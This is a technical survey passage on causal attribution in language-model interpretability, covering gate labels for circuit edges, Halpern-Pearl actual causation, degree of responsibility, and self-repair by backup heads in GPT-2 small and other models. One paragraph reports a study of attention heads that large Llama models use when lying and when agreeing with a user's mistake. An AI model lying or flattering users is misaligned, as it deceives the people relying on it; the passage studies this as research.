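The experiments tested the method on GPT-2 small with three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Alice". In the greater-than task, the correct completion of "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" is a number above 17, and the corrupted prompt changes 1517 to 1501. In the agreement task, the correct completion of "Many girls insulted" is "themselves", and the corrupted prompt has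 "girl" instead of "girls".

To check the labels, they removed one or two edges entering the same component and measured the change in the output by KL divergence, which is zero when the output probabilities stay the same and grows as they diverge. They repeated this 30 times for each receiving component, on the indirect-object task. For AND gates, removing two edges had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two edges had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR result is weak confirmation, since they labelled an edge OR partly because noising it alone did little. The AND and ADDER results are more informative, since the labelling did not compare removing one edge with removing two.

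The combined circuits were also more complete. At sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for EAP, which should miss every OR edge when it uses noising alone.

If each search keeps an arbitrary input of every OR gate, repeated searches should disagree. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and measured the Hamming distance between pairs of circuits, which counts the edges present in one circuit but not in the other. The table shows how much larger the average distance was for noising alone than for the combined method, on the indirect-object task:

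| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The other two tasks gave similar results. Exchanging one edge for another adds 2 to the distance, so in the largest circuits the combined method reduced the difference by about 64 exchanges per pair with ACDC and about 255 with Edge Pruning. The small gain for EAP fits the theory, because a search that finds no OR edges cannot choose arbitrarily among them. But the combined method for Edge Pruning averages two masks, and averaging would make circuits more alike even in a network with no OR gates.

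The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, except with EAP, where they were clearly more faithful. Both were more faithful than the denoising circuits. The second corollary predicts the similarity between combined and noising circuits, because one edge from each OR gate is enough for faithfulness. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes the advantage of their circuits hard to demonstrate, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

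They also replaced whole gates to measure how much each kind contributes. ADDER gates contributed the most by a clear margin. The labelling may partly explain this, since an edge with a strong effect is more likely to pass the threshold in both directions.

### How far to trust the gate labels

Some independent evidence for the labels comes from an earlier study that worked out what many heads in the indirect-object circuit do. Chen and colleagues found that OR edges into a component nearly always came from heads with the same function, while AND edges came from heads with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern, received AND edges both from heads that detect a repeated token and from heads that copy information about the previous token.

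But an ordinary sum can produce any of the three labels. In the network with two large heads, H₁ adds 3 to the logit difference regardless of the other heads' outputs. Suppose "is" and "are" are the only possible tokens, and a search keeps an edge when the KL divergence exceeds 0.5.

| | b = −2 | b = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in L from noising H₁ | −3 | −3 |
| Change in L from denoising H₁ | +3 | +3 |
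| KL divergence from noising H₁ | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| KL divergence from denoising H₁ | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Label at a threshold of 0.5 | OR | AND |
| Label at a threshold of 0.05 | ADDER | ADDER |

Like log-probability, KL divergence barely changes when the model is nearly certain, so the same contribution can pass the threshold in one direction but not the other. Measuring the change in L shows that the head is additive. For a pair, one can also check whether the joint effect on L equals the sum of the single effects.

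The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the denoising circuit is much larger than the noising circuit, it includes weak ADDER edges that the noising circuit omits, and these are mislabelled as OR. If it is much smaller, weak ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges on the indirect-object task. Mislabelling reached an acceptable level on both of their measures when the circuits were about the same size, so they used equal sizes throughout.

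If the two circuits must have the same number of edges, the number of AND labels must equal the number of OR labels, whatever the network is like, because both circuits contain the ADDER edges. Suppose a task uses 40 AND edges, 10 OR edges and 50 ADDER edges. A perfect noising search would return the 90 AND and ADDER edges, and a perfect denoising search would return the 60 OR and ADDER edges. Cutting the noising circuit to 60 by dropping its 30 weakest ADDER edges leaves those edges only in the denoising circuit. The method then reports 40 OR edges, 30 of which are really ADDER edges.

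Such errors matter more when researchers use the labels to change a model. *CLUE* (2025) uses the gates to decide which parts of a model to change so that it forgets something. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, translates the circuits of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B into logical formulas and uses a solver to count the conflicts between tasks. If one task uses an edge that another needs removed, an OR label resolves the conflict, because the first task can use another input. If the edge is really a weak ADDER edge, removing it harms performance on the first task, and the formula leaves this out.

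### Does it occur in large language models?

Mueller warned in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller noted that when an effect has several causes, they usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference and can be found by removing it alone. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, treating overdetermination and redundancy as the same thing and calling it ubiquitous in neural networks.

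A strict demonstration for two components would have to show four things on the same prompts:

- Denoising either component restores the behaviour.
- Noising either component leaves the logit difference almost unchanged.
- Noising both breaks the behaviour.
- Neither component changes its own output when the other is absent.

The second condition rules out ordinary addition, and the fourth rules out preemption, where one cause stops a backup from acting. None of the later results meets all four conditions.

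*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows how easily heads whose effects add up can look redundant. In models that answer questions about images, some heads promote the answer expected from training (the prior answer) over the one the image supports. Qwen-VL 7B has 21 such heads. In 85.5 per cent of the examples where removing all 21 changed the answer, no single removal did. Judged by the answers alone, each head would have a PN of 0 on those examples. But single removals still lowered the prior answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so the heads made separate, partial contributions. In PaliGemma 3B, the corresponding share of examples was 35.3 per cent, and one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect.

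Larger models offer more suggestive evidence. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identifies heads that two 70-billion-parameter Llama models use both when they lie and when they agree with a user's mistake. Replacing these heads with their mean values had no more effect than replacing random heads, although other tests indicated that they were sufficient. In the smaller Mistral-7B, the corresponding heads passed both kinds of test. The paper attributes the difference to redundant encoding in the larger models. An OR would produce a low PN with a high PS, but the shared heads are only about 1 per cent of the total, and the explanation requires a second set of components that performs the same function. One of the sufficiency tests also erases a direction from the activations, and this removal bears on necessity.

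Other studies look for alternative circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with few edges in common can both preserve a model's accuracy, provided that their contributions to the output nearly match and the model's answers have enough margin. The theorem assumes that the contributions match, so it doesn't show how often this happens in networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a selected group of neurons in pre-trained models from three families and concluded that sufficient groups need not be unique. This can be true even when contributions simply add up. In the earlier example, any two of three heads are enough, so there are three sufficient pairs, but no head is sufficient alone. The result would be closer to the example of the two rocks if the groups shared no neurons. The paper also found that zero ablation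 and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked directly for a second circuit and did not find one. It studied how four models distinguish living things from objects. After finding a small circuit that reproduced at least 85 per cent of the behaviour by its faithfulness score, the researchers deleted its edges and ran the same search on the rest of the network. The best circuits they found there scored near zero in all four models. If two compact circuits had each been enough to produce the behaviour, the search should have found the second. The paper acknowledges that the search could still have missed a backup spread over many edges.

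The clearest example of non-additive effects comes from the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name in the indirect-object task, together with their backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing eleven of these heads together lowered the logit margin by 1.30, while the effects of removing each one alone summed to only 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the effects were roughly additive. But the backups contribute more once the main heads are gone, so this is preemption, as when Billy's rock would reach the bottle just after Suzy's, and the fourth condition fails.

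## Actual causation and the role of what is held fixed

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, but Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, so Billy's hits nothing. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. PN and PS don't distinguish the two throws, because each has a PN of 0 and a PS of 1, just as when the rocks land together.

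The two throws differ because only Suzy's rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle would have survived had Suzy not thrown. No comparable choice of facts to hold fixed makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw. Halpern and Pearl turned this reasoning into a definition of actual causation, based on whether changing the cause changes the effect while certain other facts stay fixed.

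### The three conditions

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, states the definition for a causal model in a single context. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an effect if:

1. The variables in X do take the values x in that context, and the effect occurs.
2. For some other values x′, and some set W of other variables held at values w, the effect does not occur after do(X = x′, W = w).
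3. No smaller part of X meets conditions 1 and 2.

The set W, with its values, is called the contingency. If W is empty, condition 2 is the legal "but-for" test, which requires that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant events from the cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

To apply this to the rocks, Halpern uses five variables that are each 0 or 1: Suzy throws, Billy throws, Suzy's rock hits, Billy's rock hits, and the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and hers does not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Suppose both throw. If "Suzy throws" is set to 0 while "Billy's rock hits" is held at 0, its actual value, the bottle does not shatter, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If "Billy throws" is set to 0, Suzy's rock still hits and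 the bottle still shatters, whichever other variables are held at their actual values, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Without the two variables for hits, the model would be a plain OR of the throws, and the two throws would have the same causal status.

### Three versions of the second condition

Halpern and Pearl published their original definition of actual causation in 2001 and an updated one in 2005, and Halpern modified it in 2015. The versions differ in the contingencies they allow.

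The modified version lets W take only the values that its variables actually had, while the two earlier versions let it take any values. Under the earlier versions, for example, one can show that Suzy's throw is a cause by supposing that Billy never threw. Supposing that Suzy never threw would make Billy's throw a cause in the same way, so these versions also require that the effect still occur with X at its actual value and W at w, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because the bottle stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and "Billy's rock hits" returns to its actual value of 0.

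The updated version tightened the safeguard because of an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. In the example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The original version makes A's loading a cause of the prisoner's death because his death depends on it if B shoots and C doesn't. The updated version requires the effect to occur even when only some of the variables in W take their new values. If only C's action changes, neither B nor C shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

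| Case | Candidate | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND pair | either head | cause | cause | cause |
| OR pair | either head | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Suzy's rock first | Suzy's throw | cause | cause | cause |
| Suzy's rock first | Billy's throw | no | no | no |
| Gun that nobody fired | loading it | cause | no | no |
| Antidote without poison | giving the antidote | cause | cause | part of a cause |

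For the OR pair from the previous section, the earlier versions allow H₂ to be set to its corrupted value. Success then depends on H₁, so H₁ counts as a cause. The modified version does not allow this change because H₂ was active. Under that version, the pair is the cause and each head is part of it, since both heads have to change before the outcome does. The modified version therefore distinguishes an OR from an AND, while the earlier versions give the same verdict on both. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both of the others, which makes it the strictest of the three. All three agree on but-for causes, so a head whose removal breaks the behaviour on a given prompt is always an actual cause there.

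The freedom of the earlier versions produces some odd results. In the antidote case, an assassin decides not to poison a drink, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The earlier versions allow us to suppose that the assassin did use poison, so they count the antidote as a cause of survival. Halpern also discusses an election that A wins by 17 votes to 2. The earlier versions count the 17 votes for A as causes of the victory, but not the 2 against. If there is also a third candidate who receives no votes, they count the 2 votes against A as causes as well, because some of A's supporters might have switched to the third candidate.

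This freedom would be a problem in a neural network, where activations vary continuously. In the first three-head example, the heads write 3, 0.5 and 0.5, and b is −2. Removing H₂ leaves L at 1.5, so the model still succeeds. But if the contingency may set H₁ to 1.2, L is 0.2 with H₂ and −0.3 without it, so the earlier versions count H₂ as a cause of success. In such a sum, they would count any head that raises L at all, if another head can take a suitable value. In Halpern's version of the problem, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river where 80 kilograms will kill the fish. The earlier versions count the smaller polluter as a cause only if the larger one could have dumped at least 20 but less than 80 kilograms.

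The modified version avoids this. It also suits experiments on networks because it always holds variables at their actual values, which for a clean prompt are the activations the researcher saved from the unpatched run.

### A primary head and its backup

A small circuit shows what the definition adds to noising and denoising. Head P is the primary head and B, in a later layer, is its backup:

L = −2 + P + B

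P writes 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. B writes 3 if the subject is singular and P writes 0, and otherwise writes 0. In the table, removing P means setting it to 0, its corrupted value.

| Prompt | Intervention | P | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean | remove P, let B respond | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Clean | remove P, hold B at its clean value | 0 | 0 | −2 |
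| Clean | set B to its corrupted value | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | none | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Corrupted | set P to its clean value | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | set B to its clean value | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Removing P leaves L at 1 because B takes over, so P has a PN of 0. Holding B at 0 while removing P lowers L to −2, so P is an actual cause of the success under the contingency B = 0. P corresponds to Suzy's throw, and B corresponds to Billy's rock hitting the bottle.

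Interpretability researchers already run this experiment when they compare a component's total and direct effects. They measure the total effect by changing the component and letting all later components respond, and the direct effect by changing it while holding later components at their clean activations. P has a total effect of 0 on L and a direct effect of 3. The direct effect is what P contributed to L on this prompt, and the total effect is how much L would have changed without P. Both numbers are correct, but PN depends on the total effect.

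B is 0 in both natural runs, so noising and denoising each replace 0 with 0. A study that tests one component at a time would therefore give B a PN and a PS of 0 and drop it from the circuit. B's effect appears only when P is removed. A researcher can remove P and look for later heads whose output changes, or remove P and then noise B as well, which takes L from 1 to −2.

That joint run gives the same result as holding B fixed, since B's corrupted value equals its clean one. Noising both heads therefore breaks the behaviour, as it does for an OR pair, and noising either one alone does nothing in both cases. Denoising distinguishes the two cases, because either head restores the behaviour in an OR pair but only P does here. Finding heads that matter jointly but not individually, as with the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, doesn't by itself show which kind of redundancy is present.

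### How much to freeze

A direct-effect experiment freezes every later component. Condition 2 allows any set of components to stay fixed, including none, and sometimes only a partial freeze works. Suppose that P writes nothing into L itself. Instead it switches on a relay head R, which writes 3, and B still takes over when P is silent:

L = −2 + R + B

On the clean prompt, R writes 3 and B writes nothing, so L is 1. Removing P silences R but activates B, so L stays at 1 and P's total effect is 0. Removing P with both later heads frozen at their clean values also leaves L at 1, so its direct effect is 0. P is still an actual cause, because removing it lowers L to −2 when only B is frozen. Suzy's throw has the same structure. Without her throw, the bottle stays intact if only "Billy's rock hits" is frozen at false, but it breaks if "Suzy's rock hits" is also frozen at true.

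Testing one path at a time has a similar weakness. According to Halpern, an earlier definition by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock picks a single path from cause to effect and freezes everything off it. Suppose head A activates two later heads, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing A breaks the behaviour, so A is a but-for cause. But if the researcher tests the path through one later head and freezes the other, the frozen head preserves the behaviour. The same is true with the two heads swapped, so A would fail the test on both paths.

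In some systems, freezing is never needed. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) studies fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace a breakdown to combinations of smaller failures. These contain AND and OR gates but no negation, so a failure can contribute to other failures but never prevent them. Its example is a canal lock in Utrecht that opens to let fish through when someone rings an online doorbell. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to respond to the fish on camera.

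In such a system, undoing a failure can only undo further failures, and holding any of them in place makes the breakdown harder to reverse. Under the modified definition, the contingency can therefore always be empty. The same reasoning applies to a network in which removing a component never makes a later one contribute more, so noising sets of components would find every actual cause of a success there. Experiments that freeze components matter when one component suppresses another, as P suppresses B.

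Suppose all three failures occur at the lock. Under the original and updated versions, each one is a cause, and Caltais and colleagues prove that in fault trees every cause under these versions is a single event. Under the modified version, there are two causes, each a pair of failures: the electricity and the public, and the electricity and the operator. Repairing both failures in either pair would have opened the lock.

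### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation is all-or-nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale, using the original definition. If X is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values have to change before the effect depends on X. If X is not a cause, its responsibility is 0. Holding a variable at its actual value does not count as a change. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six has a responsibility of 1.

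The table applies this to the circuits so far, with heads limited to their clean and corrupted values.

| Head | PN | PS | Modified definition | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head of the AND pair | 1 | 0 | cause | 1 |
| Either head of the OR pair | 0 | 1 | part of a cause | 1/2 |
| P, with B as backup | 0 | 1 | cause | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | neither | 0 |

P has the same PN and PS as a head in an OR pair, but its responsibility differs. In the OR pair, one active head has to be switched off before the other becomes decisive, whereas P becomes decisive once B is held at its actual value. Responsibility also measures redundancy. With five heads that are each sufficient on their own, every PN is 0, as with two, but each head's responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/5. Chockler and Halpern suggest that engineers could use responsibility to check fault tolerance, because a system can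 survive any two simultaneous failures if no component has a responsibility above 1/3.

P's score of 1 depends on accepting the run in which B stays inactive. Chockler and Halpern raise the same problem in Suzy's case, where it is somewhat unreasonable to consider a world in which Billy throws accurately and his rock still misses. If such settings are excluded, we have to suppose that Billy did not throw. That counts as a change, so Suzy's responsibility falls to 1/2. The corresponding step for the circuit is to cut off B's information about the subject of the sentence. If the model has a variable for that information, P's score also drops to 1/2.

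Another weakness, according to *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), is that the measure depends only on the size of the smallest set to which a cause belongs, not on how many such sets there are. At the fish lock, each of the three failures has a responsibility of 1/2, although the electricity belongs to both pairs and the other two failures to one each. The paper proposes a measure based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The three failures can be repaired in six orders, and in each order the credit goes to the repair that lets the lock open. The electricity gets the credit in four orders and the other two failures in one each, which gives shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

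Whether Shapley shares are an improvement depends on the purpose, because they sum to 1 and so compare components within one circuit, whereas degrees of responsibility can be compared across circuits. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, adds that degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. This supports using the measure for questions about people, but gives only weak support for applying it to attention heads.

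Chockler and Halpern also define blame as the expected degree of responsibility given what an agent believed before acting. A head has no beliefs, but we can average its degree of responsibility over prompts instead. If two heads form an AND on half of the prompts and an OR on the other half, each has a PN of 0.5 and an average responsibility of 0.75.

### The cost of finding actual causes

Checking a proposed contingency takes one run of the model, but finding one can take an enormous number of runs. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The earlier definitions are no easier. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) reports that the problem under the original definition is NP-complete when all variables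 have two values and belongs to a harder class otherwise, and it places the updated definition in a harder class again. Caltais and colleagues show that finding causes under the updated and modified definitions is less complex in fault trees than in general. Under the modified definition, holding other variables fixed doesn't help in a fault tree, so it is enough to check that the breakdown disappears when every failure in the candidate cause is undone and returns if any one of them is left in place.

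GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For a head in the first layer, a researcher could freeze or leave free each of the 132 heads in later layers, which gives 2¹³², or about 5 × 10³⁹, possible contingencies on one prompt. Searching them all is infeasible, so in practice the researcher has to narrow the problem or accept an approximate answer.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, from August 2026, computes exact answers but restricts the problem to a network's inputs. In its running example, a network rates loan applicants, and a causal model describes how their features affect one another (e.g. high expenses can lead to negative cashflow). Each feature can be changed as part of the candidate cause, frozen at its actual value, or left to follow its equation. With 28 features, there are 3²⁸ (about 2.3 × 10¹³) combinations.

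The algorithm tests contingencies in groups. For a candidate cause, it leaves the role of every other feature undecided and calculates the range of values each could take. It then passes these ranges through the network to bound the output. If every output in the resulting range keeps the prediction, no contingency in the group can change it, so the algorithm discards the group. If every output changes the prediction, the algorithm has found a cause. Otherwise, it sets the role of one more feature, which splits the group in two, and tests each smaller group. The algorithm found every minimal cause in models of up to 28 features within 180 seconds per case. In 68.7 per cent of the cases, there was more than one minimal cause, so a method that stops at the first would usually give an incomplete explanation.

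*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) also works on inputs. It explains why a car steered by a neural network crashed on a track with obstacles. The method starts from a track with every obstacle masked and looks for a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when restored, which is a form of denoising. Estimates of responsibility guide the search to save time. The causal model connects the obstacles directly to the outcome and treats the controller as a black box, so it has no internal variable to freeze and cannot detect a backup inside the network.

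Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, present an approximate method that could in principle be applied to internals. It uses beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step and extends those. It needs a way to test whether the outcome still occurs after an intervention, and a heuristic that estimates how close the outcome is to not occurring. The method runs in polynomial time, looks for the full set of causes rather than one, and handles random variables and variables with more than two values. Reyd and colleagues also prove that when the causal graph is known, the search can be split into smaller problems without losing any causes.

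In a language model, a patched run would serve as the test, and L would be an obvious heuristic. But L could mislead the search in the cases where the search is most needed. In the circuit with P and B, L stays at 1 if we only remove P or only freeze B, and changes only if we do both. A search that ranks single steps by L would therefore rank neither above an irrelevant step. Reyd and colleagues acknowledge that each problem needs its own heuristic. They tested the method on artificial causal models, not on the internals of a network.

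### Averaging over contingencies

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) combines PN and PS with the modified definition. Its main example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all women. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. She would still have been refused if she had been a man, because she would have failed the credit check, or if her credit had been good, because the bank would not have looked at it. Even so, her gender led to the refusal.

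The example has the same structure as the backup circuit. Alice's gender corresponds to P, and failing a credit check corresponds to B, which takes effect only when P is absent. If we change her gender while holding fixed that she did not fail a check, the bank grants the loan, so her gender counts as a cause. Holding facts fixed in this way never makes her credit a cause. Urbaniak and colleagues argue that PN and PS give the wrong result here because they hold nothing fixed between cause and effect.

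Their measure, probabilistic causal impact, tests whether the outcome persists when a candidate cause keeps its actual value and whether it changes when the candidate changes. They run both tests while holding various sets of variables at their actual values, and average the results. Halpern's definition requires at least one set to reveal the dependence, whereas this measure depends on how much probability a chosen distribution gives to the sets that reveal it. Sampling can estimate the average without trying every set. Under conditions that they state, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause.

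In their scaling test, which had a 60-minute limit, exact enumeration ran out of time at 17 variables. The sampling method continued to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and with 89 it still identified the right causes 85 per cent of the time. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which is at the top of that range, and it has far more neurons than that.

Sampling can miss a cause that only one rare contingency reveals, and in the worst case finding it takes as much work as enumeration. The score also depends on the distribution, which the analyst chooses. Urbaniak and colleagues consider this an advantage because the analyst can give little weight to far-fetched contingencies, but two researchers could score the same head differently even if they agree about every run. Their applications include an epidemic simulation and a model for valuing houses. In each case the variables belong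 to a causal model of the subject, so the method has yet to be tried on components inside a language model.

Urbaniak and colleagues also describe a simpler combination, proposed by Pearl, that applies the all-or-nothing definition in each context and then reports the probability that the candidate is a cause. For a network, this means counting prompts, as with PN. Suppose P is the primary head on 100 clean prompts where the model succeeds, and its backup fully replaces it on 60 of them. P then has a PN of 0.40, but it is an actual cause on all 100. Reporting both numbers would show how often P caused the success and how often the model needed P to succeed. Counting actual causes takes 100 extra runs if the researcher already knows which components to freeze.

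### Normality and rival definitions

Holding a variable fixed can also produce causes that few people would accept. In another of Halpern's examples, the assassin poisons the drink, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good, but only because the bodyguard has already added an antidote. The victim survives. If the poison is held fixed, survival depends on the antidote, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause of survival, even though the assassin would not have poisoned the drink without it.

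A network could contain the same pattern. Suppose head G writes 2 into L, a later head N responds to G by writing −2, and the rest of the network contributes 1. L is 1, and removing G leaves it at 1 because N then writes 0. Holding N at −2 while removing G gives −1, so G is an actual cause of the success, although its contribution only cancels the −2 that it triggers in N.

This case is hard to tell apart from the backup circuit. In both, removing the earlier head raises the later head's output by exactly the amount lost. B rises from 0 to 3, and N rises from −2 to 0. We describe B as a backup and N as a countermeasure only because we take an output of 0 to be normal for each. If N wrote −2 on every prompt except when G was missing, "backup" would seem the better word.

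Halpern addresses this by adding information about what is normal. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) calls the absence of this information a serious defect in the Halpern–Pearl definition and argues that structural equations alone cannot settle what caused what. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) notes that judgements of normality and typicality are well known to affect what people call a cause. In the extended theory, a contingency counts only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. If the assassin uses poison with no antidote to prompt him, that contradicts the story and makes the world less normal than the actual one, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

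It isn't obvious what "normal" should mean for activations. We could allow only combinations that occur on real prompts, but P and B are never both inactive when the subject is singular, so this rule would exclude the run that shows P to be a cause. A looser rule that allowed this run would probably also allow the one that makes G count as a cause. Intuition is less help here than in the examples about assassins and bodyguards, because people have few intuitions about attention heads.

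For the same reason, it is difficult to choose between definitions by comparing their answers on examples. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the best hope is to show that one is useful. In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) object that researchers fit each definition to the known examples, then revise it when someone finds a new counterexample. Most of those examples involve a few binary variables, so they are weak evidence that a definition will work for artificial or biological neural networks.

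Albantakis and colleagues start instead from general principles about causation. They consider all possible states of the other elements at once, with equal weight, rather than searching for a single contingency, and they assign each causal link a strength. They designed their account for discrete systems, including artificial neural networks, and apply it to a toy image classifier. It covers causes and effects one time step apart. They say it could extend to longer intervals, but it would then leave out the actual states in between. A researcher has to hold those states fixed to find the contribution of a head with a backup.

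## Backup components and self-repair in language models

When researchers remove one component of a language model, later components often partly compensate, which is called self-repair. The circuit with head P and its backup B would show self-repair, and so would the pair G and N, where the later head only stops cancelling the earlier one. The earlier head has a PN of 0 in both cases. Whether self-repair in real models is preemption therefore depends on what the later components contributed before the removal.

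### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first example came from GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, in which the model must predict "Mary" rather than the repeated name "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) worked backwards from the logits to find the heads responsible. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

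The search also found two less expected groups of heads. Negative name movers push the output away from the name that the name movers promote. Backup name movers start copying the right name to the output only after the researcher knocks out the main name movers. The same knockout also weakens the negative name movers' effect, so the early evidence of self-repair already included reduced opposition as well as increased contributions from backup heads.

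One early explanation for backup components was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not depend on any one of them. A model trained this way might well develop backups.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at a time and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the logit of the model's top token. They called this self-repair the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones.

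In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the later changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Much of this recovery came from late MLP layers rather than backups. These layers often lower the score of the top token, and they lowered it less after the removal. When the researchers removed attention layer 23 (of 32), almost all of the response came from them.

McGrath and colleagues distinguish the two patterns with a toy model, y = x + f, in which x normally equals the input u. In erasure, f is −x, so y is always 0. In self-repair, f is 0 while x equals u and becomes u when x is set to 0, so y is u either way. Setting x to 0 therefore leaves y unchanged in both cases. They suggest that actual causation might settle which component is responsible for an output. But Halpern's modified definition does not distinguish the two cases, because holding f at its actual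 value makes y depend on x in both.

### Repair on ordinary text

The early studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text, removing one head at a time. With Pythia-1B, for example, they used a million tokens from the model's own training data and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

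self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation and identify two mechanisms that contribute to it.

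The first is LayerNorm, the normalisation step that divides the final residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the factor falls to some smaller value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 per cent change in scale has repaired more than half of the loss, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. (They also give the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they treat it as a rough indication.)

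Rescaling by the final LayerNorm matters less for PN. Dividing the whole residual stream by a different positive number changes the size of the logit difference L but, apart from the effect of a small constant term, not its sign. If success means that L is above zero, rescaling can rarely turn a failure into a success. It can still shrink any score based on the average change in L.

The second mechanism is erasure by individual neurons. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron that depends on it subtracts 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair. A few neurons can account for much of this self-repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the most responsive neuron in the final MLP layer offset at least a tenth of one head's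 direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the tokens tested. The neurons that respond vary with the prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

Neither mechanism involves a backup, but Rushing and Nanda also report evidence of real backups. When they gave the backup name movers in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the main name movers receive, the backups copied names too. This fits what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which several heads can perform the same task, the earliest one performs it, and its output signals to later heads that the task is done. If the first head is missing, the signal for the task remains and a later head responds to it, which would be preemption. They present the idea as speculative and note that some other types of head, such as induction heads, do not seem to be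 repaired.

### Searching for backups after a removal

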